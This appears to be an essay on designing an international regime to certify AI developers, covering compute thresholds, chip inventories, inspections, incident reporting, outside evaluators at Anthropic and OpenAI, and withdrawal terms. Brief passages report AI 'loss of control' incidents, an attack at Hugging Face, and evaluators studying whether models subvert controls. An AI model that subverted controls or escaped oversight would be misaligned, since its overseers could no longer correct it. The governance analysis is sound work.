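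Other countries may resent rules made by the United States and China. The Tribune warns that the existing dialogue between the two could eventually become an effort to write rules for everyone else. In the draft agreement, the two powers would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and decide which countries could sit in on their meetings. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway because of American and Chinese influence, and would let the ruling council grow. This is probably true of states that import their chips, though they would join because they had little choice.

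### What the thresholds would catch today

The training thresholds date from 2023 and 2025, and models have changed a lot since. The figures below are partly outside estimates.

| Model or limit | FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold in the coalition agreement | 10²² | 0.01 |
| Licensing threshold for the IAIO; ban in the coalition agreement | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
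| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The example threshold Trager and colleagues gave in 2023 was about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, then the leading model. It would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be the same fraction of Grok 4's training compute. But if better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² FLOP to cover models as capable as those it covered in 2023.

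The two updated figures differ by a factor of more than 800, so a regulator has to decide what the threshold is for. A high threshold is enough for monitoring the leading developers. To stop a particular capability from spreading, a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold, which means more developers will need licences each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. National regulators could probably review that many, but not the far larger number above 3 × 10²² FLOP.

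The coalition's ban has also loosened in effect. At the same rate of progress, a developer could match DeepSeek V3 in December 2026 with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the ban's threshold, though it would still need approval. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research.

The threshold of 1,000 chips for data centres needs a better unit. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, but the same number of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could do it in under two weeks. Trager and colleagues noted that total computing speed might be a better measure. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips already uses such a measure.

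### When rival bodies recognise different developers

There may never be a single regime. WAICO could certify Chinese developers while an American-led group such as Pax Silica certified its own, though neither does this now. A company could then be fully recognised by WAICO but not by the American-led group.

In 2021, the United States relied on the World Health Organization (WHO) when deciding which Covid-19 vaccines to accept as proof of vaccination from foreign travellers. It accepted China's Sinovac, which its own regulator had never approved, because the WHO had approved it. It did not accept Russia's Sputnik V, which around 70 countries had approved but the WHO had not. A technical body that both camps trusted could play the same role for AI without needing the power to limit anyone's training.

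However, members of the same international body do not always accept each other's certifications. China and the EU countries all belong to ICAO, and China's regulator certified the C919 airliner in 2022. In 2025 the head of the EU's aviation safety agency said that European approval would take another three to six years.

Rival certifiers might also compete by being lenient. Shipowners used to move vessels from one private inspection society to another to avoid expensive repairs, until the leading societies agreed on rules for transfers. An AI company without strong ties to any country would be tempted to do the same. A state that imports its chips would have less choice, because it would need a certificate that its supplier accepts. For most such states, the certificate will have to be acceptable to the United States, at least until China has enough chips to export.

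The camps still overlap. Kenya and Kazakhstan belong to WAICO and signed the September declaration, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the declaration and the Pax Silica text. These countries would lose from a split and might press the rival bodies to accept each other's findings. The Tribune argues that India could also use the rivalry to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves.

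### Should any regime license superintelligence?

A licence is useful only if the regulator can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues argue that no one, including regulators and international standards bodies, can do this for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably follow human values. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A regulator could not safely test for that ability by letting a system try, so a licence would show only that the developer had followed the required procedure.

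Many people outside their institute also favour a prohibition. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A few weeks earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That deadline is now a few weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any red lines.

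Someone who shares LeCun's view of the 2026 incidents would think a ban sacrifices a lot for little benefit. Also, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a ban has to set its limit well below the feared capability and will stop many ordinary models too. Scher and colleagues accept this for the sake of a safety margin, which is reasonable only if the danger is as great as they believe.

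Even the ban's proponents don't want it to be permanent. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Someone would eventually have to judge whether the project was safe enough, so the ban's proponents and supporters of licensing disagree partly about how much evidence to demand and whether a private company could ever qualify.

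Under a certification regime, the IAIO could require its members to license frontier models up to a certain capability and prohibit any beyond it. Several leading developers say that superintelligence is their goal, so national regulators would eventually have to refuse licences to companies they had licensed for years.

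## What an outsider would have to do to be recognised

Most proposals for a regime focus on its founding members. A state that applied later would already have chips and models that no inspector had seen, and members would have to decide what it must show them before they sold it more chips. The conditions below seem hard to omit. They apply to states, because a company cannot give foreign inspectors a legal right of entry.

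### A national authority and a full declaration

An applicant would first need a public authority with the power to license developers, enter data centres, demand records and stop a training run. Otherwise members would have nobody to hold responsible when a company broke the rules. Trager and colleagues note that the FATF scores countries against 11 "immediate outcomes" as well as reading their statutes. Members could judge the authority's effectiveness in a similar way, for example by checking whether it had ever refused a licence. If the authority was too new to have a record, it could order a data centre to stop a job while inspectors timed the response.

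The main expense is staff, because regulators compete with developers for the same specialists. A government may also find it politically very hard to let an official shut down its only national AI champion.

The applicant would then declare its AI chips, the sites that hold them, and its large models. For each model, it would state the training data, methods and compute, and the location of every copy of the weights. Trager and colleagues suggest a register of chip owners with a unique number for each chip, so that inspectors could match each installed chip to a sale. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, so members could act without proving that a secret training run had taken place.

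Rivals could use a full declaration to learn how much compute a country has and where to attack it. Leading powers would therefore want to leave out their military data centres, as India left out its military reactors. But chips can move between sites, so the declared total would then mean little. Members might settle for counting military chips without asking what they are used for.

### The first inventory

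Inspectors would compare the declaration with sales records and with what they found on site. Suppose a state that imports its chips declares 60,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors find them all, but the records suggest that another 3,000, or 5 per cent more, may be missing. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in:

10²⁴ ÷ (3,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about 10 days

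An outsider would need about 2.6 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That 2.6-year gap would be alarming under the coalition's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but fairly tolerable if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP.

Members could therefore start from the warning time they want and work out how many missing chips they can accept:

acceptable gap = limit ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds of warning)

| Training limit | Time 3,000 missing chips would need | Largest gap that gives a year's warning | Share of the 60,000 declared |
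|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 days | 79 chips | 0.13% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 96 days | 790 chips | 1.3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 years | 7,900 chips | 13% |

The IAEA plans its inspections in a similar way. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, members would have to reduce the acceptable gap from 7,900 chips to about 290 within three years to keep a year's warning of the same capability. The owner of the 3,000 chips would also gain by waiting. If it waited about a year and then trained for 11 months, it could match a 10²⁶ run done today in a total of 1.9 years.

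An honest applicant might fail this test, because an owner who threw away broken chips without recording their serial numbers could not prove that they no longer existed. Satellites would not help much in finding hidden chips, since 3,000 H100s need only about 4 megawatts. Members could admit such a state provisionally, with short-notice visits and a low quota of new chips, until it had accounted for most of the missing ones. South Africa could satisfy the IAEA partly because its enrichment plant had kept its operating records, so a government that might apply one day should start keeping good chip records now.

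The method would not work for China, because no plausible inventory would remove enough of the uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled there. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. China's entry would therefore have to depend much more on intelligence, interviews and monitoring of the sites it declared.

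### Inspection after entry

The declared chips are a greater danger than the missing ones. Running together, the 60,000 declared chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 hours and 10²⁶ in 48 days, so a yearly visit would be close to useless. Large sites would need instruments that report continuously, or resident inspectors until those instruments are ready.

An international inspectorate would struggle with the amount of material. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff from METR (a non-profit that assesses risks from AI) and a researcher from another group spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The inspectorate would have far more sites to cover and would probably rely on AI too.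 It would need to avoid using a developer's own model to check that developer.

### Reporting incidents

After recording the Australian portal breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. A recognised state should have to make its companies report serious incidents to the regulator within a few days, and it should have to pass the warning on to any affected country. EU data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of most personal data breaches.

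Other governments may know of only a few incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may count incidents that OpenAI considers trivial, so a regime would need a common definition of an incident to settle such disputes.

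Incident reports can be used in lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to call an incident minor. International rules on air accidents reduce this problem by separating safety investigations from the assignment of blame. An AI body could likewise promise not to penalise states for incidents they report promptly, though it could not stop national courts from hearing claims. It could also treat concealment as grounds for suspension.

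### Models trained before entry

An applicant state may already have a model that members would not have let it train. Members could demand that the state delete the model, but nobody could confirm that no copy survived. A more practical rule would let the state keep using the model after safety tests but forbid substantial further training. The developer would give inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the model file, which they could later use to check whether anyone had changed the declared copy. They could not use it to detect a second copy that someone had trained further elsewhere.

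Scher and colleagues limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the compute originally used to train Llama 3.1, but developers now get large improvements from fairly small amounts of further training. The applicant's 60,000 chips could reach that limit in about 70 minutes, so inspectors would have to monitor individual jobs.

An old model trained above the compute limit is worth more when the limit is strict, because members take longer to match it. With compute needs falling threefold a year, members limited to 10²⁶ FLOP would match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ after about a year and a half. Members limited to 10²⁴ would need almost six years, or longer if the regime also restricted research. A strict regime therefore gives outsiders a strong reason to train one very large model before they apply. To weaken that incentive, members could set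 a cut-off date in the past and bar applicants from selling or deploying any model above the limit that they trained after that date.

No condition can recall weights that a company has already published. The most a state can promise is to control later releases.

### Onward transfers

A recognised state could give others a way around the restrictions, so it would have to stop its companies from reselling chips to uncertified countries, renting compute to unlicensed developers, or sending them the weights of restricted models.

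Trager and colleagues describe two useful precedents. Members of existing export control groups follow a "no undercut" policy, so one country does not make a sale that another has refused. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, tracks wood through a chain of certified traders because buyers cannot tell by looking at it whether it was responsibly sourced. It is just as hard to tell where an hour of compute or a copied file came from by inspecting it.

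These controls would be expensive for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, whose data centres rent to foreign customers. They would be even harder for Chinese developers that publish their models, since publishing a model transfers it to the whole world. If members insisted on banning publication entirely, China might well refuse to join. It would be more likely to join if the rule allowed developers to publish models that tested below a set level of capability.

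### What members would owe in return

The applicant would want reliable access to chips and markets. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because exporting countries also have other reasons for refusing a sale. A state could open its data centres and still be refused chips. Members should therefore promise to approve sales up to an agreed quota unless they can give a specific reason not to, and should have to defend any refusal before an independent panel.

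Exporters could gain from this too. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how buyers use exported chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. A reserve would make supply somewhat more secure. The IAEA keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. An AI body might do better to reserve computing time in several countries than to stockpile chips, which go out of date.

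To protect secrets, inspectors should collect only what a rule requires, and should face penalties for leaks and a waiting period before they work for a rival developer. The state could withhold sensitive details from a published report, but it should disclose in the report that it has done so and whether they affected the conclusions.

Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states enough influence over decisions to make them join. Consensus would also let any member block an applicant, as China has blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Forest Stewardship Council has three chambers with equal voting power, for environmental, social and economic interests. An AI body could similarly have one chamber for frontier states, such as the United States and China, and another for all other states. If changing a training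 limit required a majority in both chambers, neither group could change it alone.

**Suspension and appeal.** Members would have to act before an appeal was decided, because the state in the example could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 48 days. In urgent cases they could stop chip shipments at once, as long as they gave the state their evidence and a panel heard its appeal within a month. If the state won, they would restore its quota and make up the missed deliveries.

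The United Nations' experience with terrorism sanctions shows the value of a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European measures against Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or heard his reply. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people who wanted to be removed from the list. Governments might still act alone in an emergency. Trager and colleagues cite Britain's decision to halt flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed, and note that other countries may consider such a decision when making their own.

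### How a firm could qualify

A developer in a certified state would apply to the national regulator for a licence. A developer in an uncertified state would have to persuade its government to apply for certification, or move to a certified state. Governments without enough specialists could ask the international organisation to monitor their firms directly, a service that Trager and colleagues designed for smaller and poorer countries. This request would give inspectors legal permission to enter.

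A government might request direct monitoring for one company while keeping everyone else's data centres closed. Members should refuse, because the company could then do its permitted work at the open site and its prohibited work at a closed one. Direct monitoring should make up for the lack of a regulator, but the state would still have to declare all its large sites.

Private certification would be simpler. More than forty organisations audit forestry companies for the Forest Stewardship Council, and another body checks the auditors. But a private certificate cannot protect members against the developer's own government, which might secretly order the developer to break the rules. The certificate could still be useful evidence for a regulator deciding whether to grant a licence.

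A company that moved to a certified state would have to declare its old models and its owners. Otherwise, an uncertified developer could gain recognition by opening a subsidiary there. A decentralised network has no one who can make a declaration for all its members or promise that they will stop when told. Its participants could only follow the laws of the countries they lived in.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

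On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control.

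In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic kept the right to redact narrowly defined information but gave up any veto over METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

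OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the reported terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work or access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access close to an employee's | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
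| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information |
| METR | OpenAI | Assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
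| Transluce | OpenAI | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

The promise has already produced some useful public criticism. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might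 already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic did not believe they had.

The evidence is hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could say where redactions had affected its conclusions, which was an improvement on some earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the same report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

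OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more staff and that no standards yet existed for such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their terms fall short of the September pledge. One encouraging term lets Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access, a freedom that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

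None of this is international recognition, because the companies choose the evaluators and agree the terms with them, and no government grants a developer chips, market access or sanctions relief because of what METR or Apollo finds. Faculty's position is especially awkward because its parent company already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

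Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but that it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, and the bank cannot dismiss them. If a certified national regulator appointed METR's staff and gave them similar powers, their findings could support recognition. Their experience would also help an inspectorate, which will face the same arguments about secrets.

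### Leaving, and relaxing the limits

Governments are more likely to join an agreement if they know how to leave it. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave as the treaty provides or with every party's consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 lets a state leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause, and could not.

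Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their obligations. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members might qualify. This seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee it. Courts are also strict about such claims. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances entitled it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. An AI treaty should therefore have its own withdrawal clause.

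Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He has in mind an outsider that was far behind but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Members need to be free to train again before that outsider's data centre is ready. Four months is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

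Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. They would require it to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its AI chips. This protects the remaining members much better but could deter governments from joining. Four months is ample time for a breakout, since the state in the example could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days if inspectors stopped watching when it gave notice.

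A better rule for chip importers would continue inspections throughout the notice period and attach permanent conditions to every chip bought under the certificate. A state could still leave, but those chips would have to stay under inspection or go back to the supplier. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a condition on American chips, and nobody could enforce it.

A regime must also decide when to relax its limits. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what achievement would end it. He proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could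 extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A condition that is both accurate and easy to check is hard to find. A fixed date is clear, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. If the condition were a long period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately, and a good record with today's models would not prove that stronger ones were safe. Finke considers progress in safety research the most accurate guide, but experts do not yet agree on how much would be enough. His two-stage plan sensibly postpones that argument, but it gives any party that wants the agreement to end a reason to reject every draft.

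### Would entry reward defiance?

An outsider could train a model that members had agreed not to train, apply for recognition, and then receive chips as well. Critics made the same complaint about India's waiver. This is a real danger, especially under a low compute limit, when a single large model could stay valuable for years.

Members could reduce the reward by publishing the terms in advance, using a past cut-off date for models, and giving late applicants a smaller chip quota for their first few years. They should also write down the penalty for a relapse, which India's suppliers failed to do. If the terms were too harsh, though, an outsider with its own chip supply would stay out, and inspectors would see none of its data centres. Members would therefore probably have to offer some reward to gain access.

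### Would it create two classes of state?

The United States and China would probably have permanent influence, large numbers of chips and the most capable old models. A country that joined later would have a quota and foreign inspectors. India objects to a similar division in the NPT.

An AI regime could be fairer than the nuclear one if inspection depended on how much compute a country has. The United States and China would then face the most inspection, the reverse of the nuclear arrangement. Seats for frontier states could go to any country that currently meets a published test, so that newcomers could earn one. But the coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would give two named countries a veto from the start, and the only defence is that neither would join without one. Many smaller states might accept this unequal arrangement for the sake of safety or access to chips.

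### Would it legitimise dangerous work?

Recognition might make frontier development look safe when members had checked only that a developer followed the rules. Baker and colleagues distinguish compliance from safety, because inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit was low enough to prevent harm. Companies would be tempted to advertise recognition as proof of safety, and investors might believe them.

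The certificate could state what inspectors had checked, and members could ban anyone from using it to claim that a model is safe. Refusing to recognise a programme does not stop it, as the Israeli and North Korean nuclear programmes have shown, and inspectors learn far less from outside. These are good reasons to recognise developers of models that members are prepared to tolerate, but not to recognise an attempt to build superintelligence if regulators cannot tell whether it would be safe. An applicant would have to stop that work before it could be recognised.
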